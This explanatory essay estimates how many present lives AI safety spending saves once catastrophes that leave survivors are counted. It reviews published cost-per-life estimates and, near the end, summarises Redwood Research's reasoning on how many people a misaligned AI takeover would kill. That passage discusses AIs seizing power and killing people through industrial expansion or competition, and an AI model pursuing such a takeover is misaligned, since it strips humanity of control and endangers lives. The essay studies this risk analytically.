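# How many present lives AI safety spending saves when not every AI catastrophe kills everyone

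## The calculation, with one outcome and with several

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, through technical research and through rules for the companies and governments that build them. The usual argument for funding it is that if humanity dies out this century, the people who might have lived afterwards never will, and on some moral views that loss outweighs nearly everything else. A simpler argument counts only the people alive today. There are more than eight billion of them, and an AI catastrophe might kill them all, so even a very small cut in its probability saves a great many lives in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes.

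Suppose a donor counts only effects on people alive today (present-lives accounting) and has to choose between AI safety and malaria nets. Nets save a life for about $5,500, according to *Our Top Charities*, a list from GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the programmes that do the most good per dollar. AI safety has no comparable record, so the donor has to guess how much the spending lowers the probability of catastrophe and multiply that by the number of people a catastrophe would kill. People argue a good deal about the probability, but they usually assume with little argument that the number of deaths is the whole population of the world, which may be much too high.

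### What an existential catastrophe includes

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gives three ways it could happen: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia. Only extinction guarantees that everyone now alive dies.

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) rejects defining existential catastrophe simply as extinction, because that would leave out outcomes that worry analysts just as much. In one of her cases, a nuclear war or a pandemic destroys much of the population and the survivors live at subsistence level permanently. This is a partial die-off, a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity and leaves survivors. In another case, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world,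 which would count as an existential catastrophe even if the regime came to power without killing anybody.

Greaves adds that when people class such events as existential catastrophes, they are mostly thinking of the value lost across the whole of the future, and only secondarily of the harm in the event itself. So people apply the term mainly because of a loss the donor has decided to ignore. A probability of existential catastrophe is a probability of losing the future, so the donor needs a separate estimate of how many living people would die.

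Outcomes that leave survivors are a significant part of the existential risk from AI. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their collective future, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford, lists it alongside extinction as a catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith's much-cited *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) ends its argument with the claims that AI systems seeking power will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity and that this will be an existential catastrophe. Neither claim mentions deaths. In his chapter on AI, reproduced in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord writes that a seizure of control by AI "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" and that, with luck, the result might even be decent. A calculation therefore cannot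 treat Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century as a 10% chance that everyone dies.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an AI takeover as the seizure of effectively all power by misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that go flagrantly against their developers' intentions. This definition describes who ends up in charge, and the human death toll could be anything from none to everyone. Humanity could also be disempowered without a takeover in this sense. Ord also describes people gradually handing over more and more power until inhuman values determine the future.

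### The formula with one outcome

Let C be the money spent, N the number of people alive, and Δp the fall in the probability of catastrophe that the money buys. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the spending saves N × Δp lives in expectation, and so:

**cost per life = C / (N × Δp)**

Δp must be the absolute fall in risk. Cutting a 10% risk "by 1%" could mean going from 10% to 9% or from 10% to 9.9%, and the results differ by a factor of ten. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), an early calculation of this kind, gives the risk both before and after the reduction. Its hypothetical project, if run for the whole century, lowers the risk by 1% in relative terms, from 1% to 0.99%.

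Lewis entered the probability of *extinction*, so multiplying by the whole population is correct by definition. Someone who enters the probability of existential catastrophe and still multiplies by the whole population is making the all-extinction assumption, which is that every existential catastrophe from AI kills everyone alive. The formula looks the same in both cases, which is probably why the change of input is so easy to miss.

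The calculation makes two simplifications throughout, and both favour AI safety in the comparison. First, it counts everyone alive today equally, so a two-year-old who dies of malaria and an eighty-year-old who dies in an AI catastrophe are one life each. On Lewis's figures, the average person alive has about 32 years left, while malaria nets mostly save small children, who have far more. Second, it sets N to today's population, although many of these people would die of something else before a catastrophe decades away. *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, puts that population at 8.3 billion, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts it at 8.2 billion.

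### The formula with several outcomes

Now let the catastrophe end in more than one way. Each outcome i needs three numbers:

- qᵢ, its share of all the catastrophes in question (the shares sum to 1);
- fᵢ, its death share, the fraction of people it kills;
- dᵢ, its survivor loss, which is how bad the outcome is for one survivor as a fraction of the badness of death.

A survivor loss of 0 means that survivors lose nothing, and 1 means that they might as well have died. The loss from outcome i, as a share of everyone's lives, is then:

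**lossᵢ = fᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) × dᵢ**

In outcome i, the fraction fᵢ of people who die lose everything, and the survivors, a fraction 1 − fᵢ, lose dᵢ each. In extinction, fᵢ is 1, so the loss is 1 and dᵢ has no effect. If nobody dies, the loss is dᵢ.

The value of d is as much a moral judgement as a forecast. It can exceed 1, since Redwood Research allows that some survivors could meet fates worse than death. The border between f and d also depends on who counts as dead. Redwood Research counts a person as dead if an AI rewires them, without informed consent, into someone very different. Another author might count that person as a survivor with a d close to 1. Either convention works, as long as the same person is not counted as both dead and a survivor.

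The average loss, m, weights each outcome's loss by how often that outcome occurs:

**m = q₁ × loss₁ + q₂ × loss₂ + …**

To see what m does to the cost, write p for the total probability of catastrophe, so that outcome i has probability p × qᵢ. Suppose the spending cuts every outcome in the same proportion. Outcome i then becomes less probable by Δp × qᵢ, which saves N × Δp × qᵢ × lossᵢ lives. Summing over the outcomes gives N × Δp × m, and therefore:

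**cost per life = C / (N × Δp × m)**

This is the one-outcome cost per life divided by m, the average loss. Dropping the assumption that every catastrophe kills everyone therefore doubles the cost per life if the average loss is one half, and multiplies it by ten if the average loss is one tenth. "Lives" now include partial losses, so five survivors who each lose 0.2 of a life count the same as one death.

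Shulman and Thornley have already multiplied by a death share in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which makes a present-generation case for US government spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Because the world population is under nine billion, they give each American a 5/9 chance of dying if one occurs.

For the donor, the remaining step is the comparison with nets. Call the cost per life that AI safety has to beat the benchmark. AI safety and the benchmark cost the same when m equals the break-even average loss:

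**m\* = all-extinction cost per life / benchmark**

If the true m is above m\*, AI safety saves present lives more cheaply. If it is below, nets do.

These formulas give extinction no special status. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. As *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* explains, anyone who counts only the present generation will find the gap between peace and 99% dead far larger than the gap between 99% and 100%. In the notation above, the losses are 0, 0.99 and 1 if the survivors lose nothing more. This donor counts the last hundredth of humanity as some 83 million deaths, without the extra weight that longtermists (people who give great importance to the far future) put on extinction.

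### An invented example

The numbers here are made up for easy arithmetic. The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is 10%. A programme costing $800 million cuts it to 9.99%, so Δp is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The world has 8 billion people and the benchmark is $5,000 per life.

Under the all-extinction assumption, the programme saves 8 billion × 1/10,000 = 800,000 lives, at a cost of $1,000 each. The benchmark is $5,000 per life, so m\* is $1,000 / $5,000 = 0.2.

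Now suppose a quarter of the catastrophes kill everyone, a quarter kill half of humanity and leave the rest permanently under AI control, and the other half disempower humanity without killing anyone. Every survivor has a loss of 0.2.

| Outcome | Share of catastrophes (q) | Death share (f) | Survivor loss (d) | Loss | q × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.25 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.25 |
| Partial die-off | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.15 |
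| Disempowerment, no deaths | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Average loss (m) | | | | | 0.50 |

With m at 0.5, the 800,000 lives become 400,000 and the cost per life doubles to $2,000. AI safety spending is still 2.5 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, down from 5 times. The programme prevents 300,000 deaths, and the other 100,000 lives come from counting 500,000 survivors at 0.2 each, so a quarter of the benefit depends on d. If a donor sets d at 0, the cost per life is $2,667. A donor who thinks that living under AI control is as bad as being dead would set d at 1, which makes m = 1 and returns the cost to $1,000.

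How much the death toll matters depends on how much the spending reduces risk. If the same $800 million had reduced risk ten times as much, the all-extinction cost would be $100 and m\* would be 0.02, so AI safety would stay ahead at nearly any death toll. If it had reduced risk only a tenth as much, the cost would be $10,000 and m\* would be 2, so AI safety would lose even if every catastrophe killed everyone. Death shares would then make no difference to the donor's choice, unless some survivors do much worse than die. The all-extinction assumption can change the answer only when m\* lies between those extremes.

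The factor of 1/m also applies only if the spending cuts the risk of every outcome by the same proportion, which real projects may not do. A programme that spent the same money and removed the same 0.01 percentage points of risk, but all of it from disempowerment without deaths, would save lives at $5,000 each, the same as the benchmark. If it removed all of it from extinction, it would save lives at $1,000 each. When cuts are uneven, the weights in m should be each outcome's share of the *reduction*, which can be quite different from its share of the risk.

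Some work could save lives without lowering existential risk. Redwood Research points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, and that a measure might prevent those deaths without preventing a takeover in the long run. Or suppose that $800 million converted 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk into the risk of disempowerment without deaths. The probability of existential catastrophe would stay at 10%, so Δp would be zero and the benefit under the one-outcome formula would be zero too. Yet each affected person's loss would fall from 1 to 0.2, which comes to 640,000 lives at $1,250 each.

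### Dividing a risk and adding one

So far, the example has divided a fixed 10% probability into 2.5% extinction, 2.5% die-off and 5% disempowerment. This can only lower the estimate of lives saved or leave it unchanged, because no outcome is worse for people alive today than everyone dying (fates worse than death aside).

Another operation works in the opposite direction, adding to the 10% the risk of AI disasters from which humanity recovers. An existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, and Shulman and Thornley stress that a disaster does not count if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. The 10% therefore excludes an AI disaster that kills two billion people if the world later rebuilds. A donor who cares about present lives has every reason to count those two billion deaths.

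Suppose a recoverable AI catastrophe has a 5% probability and would kill a quarter of humanity, with no further losses for the survivors. If the same programme cuts this probability in the same proportion, from 5% to 4.995%, it saves another 100,000 lives. The total rises from 400,000 to 500,000, and the cost per life falls from $2,000 to $1,600. At that death toll, the recoverable catastrophe would need a probability of 20%, twice that of the existential kind, to bring the cost per life back down to $1,000. Adding the 100,000 lives without first dividing the existential risk by outcome gives 900,000 lives at $889 each, which makes AI safety look even better than the all-extinction assumption did.

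Outside AI, the risk of a catastrophe that doesn't kill everyone can be far larger than the existential risk. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a century and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times higher. They expect such a war to kill billions. A present-lives calculation that used only the existential figure would miss nearly all of the expected deaths. AI may be different, since a system that seized power might never give it back, but the nuclear case is a good reason not to dismiss catastrophes that leave survivors.

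The same chapter also shows how the two operations get mixed up. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war into a risk of "at least" 17% that five billion or more people die within the century. "At least" is fair for pandemics because, as they explain, the 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions and from which humanity recovers. It is less justified for AI, because Ord's 10% includes takeovers that might kill few people or none, and the chapter counts all of it as risk of five billion deaths. If half of that 10% came from outcomes that kill fewer than five billion people, the combined figure would be about 12.5%. Their death share of 5/9 errs in the other direction, since it understates the toll of an actual extinction, but the two errors may not cancel.

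Double counting is most likely with partial die-offs, because existential risk already includes those whose survivors never recover, but not those whose survivors rebuild. Forecasting questions seldom draw that distinction and tend to use a threshold of deaths instead. Shulman and Thornley use forecasts from the site Metaculus to derive a 7.6% probability that an engineered pathogen cuts the world population by at least a tenth by 2100. A pandemic that killed everyone would also meet that condition, so adding the 7.6% to Ord's 3% would count the worst pandemics twice. Subtracting the 3% from the 7.6% is unreliable too, because the estimates come from people with different views of the risk.

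In the invented example, a forecaster asked how likely AI is to kill at least a tenth of humanity should answer 10%, which is the sum of 2.5% for extinction, 2.5% for die-offs without recovery and 5% for the recoverable catastrophe. Only the last 5% should be added to the calculation, at a death share of one quarter, because the table's 400,000 lives already include the other two outcomes. The total is then 500,000 lives at $1,600 each. Adding the full 10% at that death share would count those two outcomes twice and give 600,000 lives at $1,333 each.

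## The original estimates and what they assume about deaths

Published estimates of the cost of saving a present life by reducing existential risk range from under $20 to about $100,000. Most of that spread comes from disagreement about how much risk a dollar removes. The estimates hardly differ on deaths, because nearly all of them multiply the reduction in risk by the world's whole population. Several of the best-known ones do this with a risk figure that includes outcomes other than extinction.

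### An estimate that starts from extinction

*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates what reducing existential risk is worth to someone who sees no value in creating new people. The 7.6 billion people then alive were 38 years old on average, and life expectancy was 70.5 years. If everyone had died the next day, they would have lost an average of about 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total.

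Lewis then assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, so that the risk in any one year is 1 in 10,000. A project costing $1 billion a year makes a relative cut of 1% in each year's risk, from 0.0001 to 0.000099, which is a fall of one in a million. Lewis used ranges instead of single values for the inputs, which is probably why the average fall was a little higher, at about 1.3 in a million. That average fall saves 330,000 life-years. The published cost per life-year is $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

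At 32.5 years per life, 330,000 life-years is about 10,150 lives, so $1 billion saves lives at roughly $98,000 each. GiveWell's top charities save a life for about one eighteenth of that. Lewis similarly concluded that existential risk reduction is probably not the best use of money for a donor who counts only present people, though its cost compares well with what rich countries pay for extra healthcare.

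Lewis's death toll is sound, but the estimate is a poor guide to AI safety because none of its inputs is specific to AI. The 1% is the risk of extinction from all causes, and Lewis took the effect of the spending from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biosecurity.

A commenter on Lewis's post had estimated a year earlier that AI safety research costs $125 per life saved. The commenter assumed that AI had a 1 in 10 chance of "killing everyone within the next 50 years" and that $1 billion of extra research would cut this risk by 1%. With 8 billion people, that would save 8 million lives.

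The commenter's cost estimate is nearly 800 times lower than Lewis's, even though both assumed that everybody dies and that $1 billion buys a 1% relative cut in the risk. A factor of ten comes from the size of the risk, which the commenter put at 10% and Lewis at 1%. Nearly all the rest comes from how long the cut lasts. Lewis assumed that $1 billion lowers the risk for one year out of a hundred, while the commenter assumed that it lowers the risk for the whole period. This choice of duration affects the result far more than any plausible death toll would. Neither of them had evidence for the 1% cut.

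### Averaging the costs or averaging the benefits

Lewis reports a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year. Dividing the $1 billion cost by the average benefit of 330,000 life-years gives $3,030, a third as much. Both figures come from the same model. The software gets the higher one by calculating a cost per life-year in each of many simulated cases and then averaging those costs.

Suppose a project costs $1 billion and saves either 110,000 or 550,000 life-years, with equal probability. On average it saves 330,000, at $3,030 each. But the cost per life-year is $9,091 in the bad case and $1,818 in the good case, and those two costs average $5,455. With C for a fixed cost and B for an uncertain benefit:

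**average of (C / B) ≥ C / (average of B)**

The two sides are equal only when B is certain. When the money achieves very little, the cost per life-year is very high, which raises the average on the left. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the project saves nobody, the average cost per life-year is infinite, even though that chance lowers the expected benefit by only a thousandth.

A donor with a fixed sum wants to know how many lives it will save on average, so the right-hand side is the one to use. It equals C / (N × Δp) if Δp is the average fall in risk.

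A rough check is to treat Lewis's published range, $1,500 to $26,000, as the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The median cost is then about $6,200 and the mean about $9,100, close to the published $9,200. Cost divided by average benefit is about $4,300. That is still above $3,030, but Lewis warns that the choice of distributions can move the mean by a factor of two or so. The headline figure therefore makes existential risk reduction look two or three times as expensive as it should to this donor, though nets are still far more cost-effective.

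The ratio between the two averages grows very quickly with the uncertainty. For a lognormal distribution it is exp(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Lewis's range has a σ of about 0.87, which gives a ratio of about 2. Estimates for AI safety alone tend to be far more uncertain.

### Existential risk multiplied by everyone alive

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, compare how much AI safety and preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity do for the long-term future. Citing unpublished results, they also report that AI safety saves lives in the present generation at $16 to $12,000 each. They compare this range with GiveWell figures of $900 to $7,000.

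The AI part of their model is based on earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. Denkenberger's group raised the assumed cost of a researcher, dropped one calculation method, and switched from the average researcher to the marginal one. They estimate the value of an extra dollar after the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety. Together these changes roughly doubled the estimated cost-effectiveness of AI safety and made the estimate much more uncertain.

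Their main results are in shares of humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't measure deaths. They estimate that an extra dollar spent on AI safety preserves between 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 5 × 10⁻¹² of that potential (the 5th and 95th percentiles). If every loss of potential meant that all 8 billion people died, a dollar would save between 0.000064 and 0.04 lives, which is $25 to $15,600 per life. The published range of $16 to $12,000 is close to this and somewhat lower at both ends. Allowing for catastrophes with survivors should have made their range higher, so they appear to have assumed that everyone dies, even though their risk figure covers any permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

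The averaging problem is also severe for this range. If $16 and $12,000 are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, σ is about 2. The mean cost per life saved is then about $3,300, roughly level with GiveWell, but cost divided by average benefit is about $58, which puts AI safety far ahead. The $58 is the right figure for a donor who maximises expected lives saved and trusts the distribution. The distribution is hard to trust, though, because about half of the expected benefit comes from the most optimistic 2% of cases, and nobody has evidence about what those cases look like.

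A sister paper compares the same AI model with resilient foods, meaning ways to feed people if sunlight or industry fails, and also finds that AI safety is probably less cost-effective. According to a comment under *Introducing Impact List* (2026), the launch post for a website that ranks philanthropists by the lives their donations save, external analyses found a smaller gap between the two. One such analysis estimated that a pilot project would cost about $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. These criticisms concern the estimate for resilient foods and don't change the one for AI safety.

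The plainest example of the all-extinction assumption dates from 2022. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, doubted that existential risk would still be the top priority for someone indifferent to future generations. The writer took an estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%, guessed that the spending would have to last 30 years, and used Ord's 10% for the total risk:

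**$3 billion / (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1) = $375 per life**

It wasn't clear whether the 1% cut was relative or absolute. The writer treated it as relative, which seems sensible. An absolute cut of one percentage point would have given $37.50.

Ord's 10% is the weak point, because it includes catastrophes with survivors, yet the formula counts 8 billion deaths for each one. Oddly, the writer handled nuclear war better, using a 40% chance of war over the century and an average toll of 5 billion deaths to arrive at $1,250 per life. The writer used a separate death toll for nuclear war because someone had already worked one out, and assumed by default that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone.

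Because the inputs were so rough, the writer treated $375 per life for AI safety and $4,500 for global health as approximately equal, meaning within a factor of ten to a hundred. The writer argued that a *strong* preference for existential risk may need some concern for future people. Several readers thought even $375 was too optimistic, mainly because extra money buys less and less.

The same post estimates that existential risk work in general costs $125 to $1,250 per life saved. This estimate comes from a proposed fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, which saves 800,000 lives if a catastrophe kills 8 billion people.

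One reader objected that $125 per life is what somebody is willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone can save a life for that amount. The objection is right, and it applies to other similar calculations. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses probabilities from a forecasting tournament to argue that even low risks justify high spending. It improves on the extinction-only approach by also counting lesser catastrophes, but its conclusion depends on there being cost-effective ways to reduce the risk. The chapter by Shulman and Thornley is also about what governments *should* pay, whereas a donor who wants a cost per life needs to know what the money would achieve.

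The fund also included projects for which 8 billion is clearly the wrong multiplier. Some of the money would go to refuges, which might keep a few thousand people alive to restart humanity. A successful refuge would prevent extinction but save almost nobody now living. The proposer accepted a moderate penalty for this and expected it to be small, because many people who influence such funding prefer AI projects, and because the proposer thought an AI catastrophe would kill either nearly everyone or nearly no one. This is one of the few places where anyone defends the all-extinction assumption, and the proposer gives no argument for it.

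### Counting only the extinctions

In April 2023 two people on the same forum redid the calculation, this time separating extinction from other existential catastrophes. They imagined a donor with $500 million, who could save 100,000 lives through GiveWell's charities, at about $5,000 per death averted, or roughly double what Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, had put into the field so far. To save as many lives in expectation, the AI safety spending would have to lower the probability of extinction by 100,000 / 8 billion, or 0.00125 percentage points.

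One of the two then offered these inputs:

- an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can) within our lifetime;
- a 5% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives;
- a 10% chance that such a catastrophe means extinction;
- 1% of the problem solved by the money.

Multiplying 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 by 8 billion people gives 320,000 lives saved (0.00004 of the population), at $1,560 per life. That is 3.2 times as many as GiveWell would save for the same money. The participants first called it "4x" and then "about 3x".

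If they had counted all existential catastrophes as extinctions, they would have estimated 3.2 million lives saved at $156 each, similar to the other results from these years. They counted only a tenth of that benefit, and AI safety still came out ahead, but only by a factor of three. Both thought the case could go either way. That lead could easily disappear, because one of the inputs is a guess that a certain sum would solve 1% of an unsolved problem.

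The reply also pointed out that the 320,000 figure omits deaths from the nine tenths of existential catastrophes assumed not to cause extinction, which might also kill a great many people. On these inputs, the spending lowers the probability of a non-extinction catastrophe by 0.00036, so the estimate rises by 288,000 lives for every tenth of humanity that such a catastrophe kills on average. An average toll of just over a tenth of humanity would double the estimate.

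This exchange counts no deaths in nine out of ten existential catastrophes, which is the opposite error from assuming that all of them cause extinction. The 10% was a guess, and the person replying thought both it and the 5% were rather low.

### Estimates from 2026

The most detailed recent attempt is the career calculator in Hazem (2026), *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* It estimates how much good a university student would do by going into AI safety research, expressed as an equivalent donation to GiveWell's charities. Hazem chose inputs meant to be sceptical: a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe, a 5% relative cut in that risk for each doubling of the field's total research effort, and a 30% chance that the student's work would not have happened otherwise. The student works for 3.6 years before advanced AI arrives and, as a beginner, adds the equivalent of 1.7 researcher-years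 to a field total of about 15,000. The result is $13.6 million, or 3,400 lives at the calculator's figure of $4,000 per life.

Most of those lives belong to people who don't exist yet. Hazem assumes 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for some other reason, which gives about 165 billion future people. The calculator halves this, because an AI catastrophe might not be permanent, and adds the 8 billion people alive today, for a total of about 90 billion. Counting only those 8 billion divides the estimates by about eleven, so the $13.6 million becomes $1.2 million, or about 300 lives.

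Even that figure may be too high. On the listed inputs, adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.016% of a doubling. Multiplying that by the 5%, the 0.75% and the 30% gives a fall in risk of 1.8 in 100 million, which saves about 150 present lives, half the number implied by the published total.

Hazem concludes that a student will do more good in AI safety unless they can donate an average of $5.1 million a year, a figure that includes a discount on the value of GiveWell donations. For someone who counts only present lives, the threshold falls to about $450,000 a year, or half that on the listed inputs. Few graduates can donate that much, but some entrepreneurs and traders can, and Hazem was comparing AI safety with entrepreneurship.

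Hazem uses the 50% to allow for recovery when counting future generations, but counts all 8 billion living people as lost in every catastrophe. This is defensible with a risk of 0.75%, which lies between the 0.38% that skilled forecasters gave for *extinction* and the 3% that experts gave. But Hazem had credited the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety. In May 2026, after a member of the group objected, Hazem added a correction saying that the group's 2022 figure was 25%. Hazem now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

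Entering 25% in the calculator makes the result 33 times as large. But 25% is a forecast of AI catastrophe, whereas the other forecasts were of extinction. The calculator has one box for both and multiplies either probability by the number of people alive, which assumes that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

A second estimate, from 2026, shows how hard it is to be conservative about every input at once. The low case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive and assumes each has 40 years left. Extinction comes in 30 years, so they lose only the last 10, or 83 billion life-years. Twenty years of work by 10,000 researchers has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%. That saves 8.3 million life-years, or about 40 per researcher-year, which is equivalent to one person's remaining life. According to the post, donating £3,000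 a year to effective charities does slightly better.

Unlike the other estimates, this one allows for people ageing before the catastrophe. If each death counts as one life regardless of age, the total is 830,000 lives, or about four per researcher-year. The calculation doesn't multiply by the probability of extinction, so it must assume either that the 1% cut in risk is a full percentage point or that extinction is otherwise certain. If the cut were relative and the risk 10%, a year of research would save a tenth as many lives, so the "underestimate" is generous on the input that the other authors argue about most.

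Elliot Olds's Impact List is among the more optimistic estimates. For each cause, Olds enters the cost of changing an event's probability by one in a million, the fraction of the population affected, and the loss per person per year. This is more flexible than multiplying by 8 billion, because Olds could enter a separate fraction for a catastrophe that kills only some people. A reader quotes the site's result for AI existential risk as $137 per life over a 100-year horizon, which includes people not yet born.

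The site counts 80 years of healthy life as one life and estimates that a one-in-a-million cut in AI risk costs about $1.2 million. At $137 per life, that cut must save about 700,000 healthy years, or 84 for each of the 8,300 people it would save in expectation if an AI catastrophe killed everyone. A loss that large within a 100-year window means that few people could survive and go on living well, even if the population grows somewhat. Counting each person alive today as one life instead gives about $145 per life.

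### The estimates in common units

To make the estimates comparable, the table states each one as the cost of reducing the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in a million. These costs range from $200,000 to $750 million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the reduction saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Saving 8,000 lives through GiveWell's top charities costs $44 million, so under that assumption AI safety spending saves more lives per dollar whenever the reduction costs less than $44 million.

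For the two per-researcher estimates, the table assumes that employing a researcher costs $150,000 a year. At $50,000, their costs per life would be a third as high. Hazem's row uses the published total, scaled to 8 billion people. Calculating from the listed inputs instead would give a cost per life of about $3,700. Lewis's row uses cost divided by average benefit.

| Estimate | What the risk figure covers | Share of people counted as dying | Price of a one-in-a-million cut | Cost per present life |
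|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 2018 | Extinction from any cause | All | $750 million | $98,000 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, 2021 | Loss of long-term potential through AI | Apparently all | $0.2 million to $125 million | $16 to $12,000 |
| Forum estimate, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | All | $3 million | $375 |
| Proposed funding bar, 2022 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | All | $1 million to $10 million | $125 to $1,250 |
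| Forum exchange, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | A tenth, on average | $1.25 million | $1,560 |
| Hazem, 2026 | AI catastrophe, set near forecasts of extinction | All | $14 million | $1,800 |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, low case, 2026 | Extinction from AI | All | $300 million | $36,000 |
| *Introducing Impact List*, 2026 | Existential risk from AI | Probably most | $1.2 million | $145 |

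## How many people would die if AI took control

Nearly every estimate in the table above counts the whole population as dead, but the 2023 forum exchange uses a guess of one tenth. No AI takeover has happened, so there is no data to base a better figure on. People can instead list the ways a takeover might kill, guess how likely and how deadly each one is, and combine the guesses.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the most detailed estimate of how many people an AI takeover would kill. He guesses that it would kill about half of the people alive, in expectation, and everyone in about a quarter of cases. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He first wrote them to argue for a higher toll than someone else expected, but they became better known as a reply to people who expect everyone to die.

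Some of Greenblatt's definitions affect the count of present lives lost. Extinction means the takeover causes the death of every human within 300 years, so in principle many people alive today could die of old age first. He has since said that he imagines most of the deaths coming within a few years. If an AI scans someone's brain and runs it as software (an upload), he counts that person as dead unless they agreed to it or would be content with it on reflection. He also leaves out cases where AIs gain power by paying humans for it and mostly keep to the deals. Those cases are probably less deadly, so his figures may be too high for disempowerment in general.

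### Deaths as a side effect of industry

Suppose AIs hold all the power and are indifferent to humans. They would presumably build factories and power plants, then use those to build more. Greenblatt thinks this expansion would kill everyone by default. It might boil the oceans with waste heat, or use up the biosphere for energy and materials.

He also thinks that the AIs would give up almost nothing by sparing people. They could expand at full speed until they were able to build shelters, pause while they built them and moved everyone in, and then carry on. He expects this to delay them by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. A delay would reduce what an AI trying to use the whole universe could reach, because distant galaxies are receding and some pass out of reach all the time. But he puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AIs would eventually control.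 Leaving the Earth in good condition would delay them longer, but probably still by less than a year. If they kept people only as uploads, they might lose about a trillionth.

Other estimates are similar. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of small polls from December 2025, also estimates a month's delay and values it at about one part in a trillion. The philosopher Will MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), says that all of current civilisation needs about one part in 10 trillion of the resources in the solar system alone. If any of these figures is even roughly right, an AI needs only a very slight reason to keep people alive.

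Greenblatt suggests two possible sources of such a reason. The AI might care a little about humans because of how its preferences formed in training. Or others who want humans to survive, such as aliens the AI expects to meet, might offer it something in return. He includes "acausal trade" in this second source, meaning bargains between parties who can never communicate, where each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. When a reader asked how much of his optimism depended on each source, he guessed 60% trade and 40% kindness, so his optimism relies heavily on the behaviour of beings nobody has ever observed.

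He thinks there is about an 85% chance that a small motive exists, but about a 20% chance that it won't be enough. He gives three reasons why it might not be.

An impatient AI might kill people even if it cared slightly about them. If it cares much more about this month than about the distant future, a month's delay to spare them could mean losing far more than a millionth of what it values, and a slight concern for humans would not be enough for it to accept that loss. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, since much of what they want would have lost its value by the time they won, and they would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

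Another is competition. If ten AIs are racing to claim resources and one stops for a month to build shelters, the other nine take what it would have claimed. The one that stopped could lose most of its share, even though the ten together lose almost nothing. Unless they can agree to stop together, they might all keep going.

The last is error or neglect. People and organisations are very bad at acting on small priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work. An AI might sincerely prefer that humans survive but never act on that preference, although Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

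Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then allows for perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than slightly, enough to give humans over a thousandth of its resources. This would overcome most of the obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to about 15%. He also accounts for the possibility that some AIs may not want rapid expansion. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

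If AI took control, the expected death toll would be about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, disasters that kill a large fraction but not everyone for 7, and all the milder cases for 7. These figures imply that those large disasters kill about 70% of people on average, and the milder cases about 9%.

### Deliberate killing and deaths in the struggle

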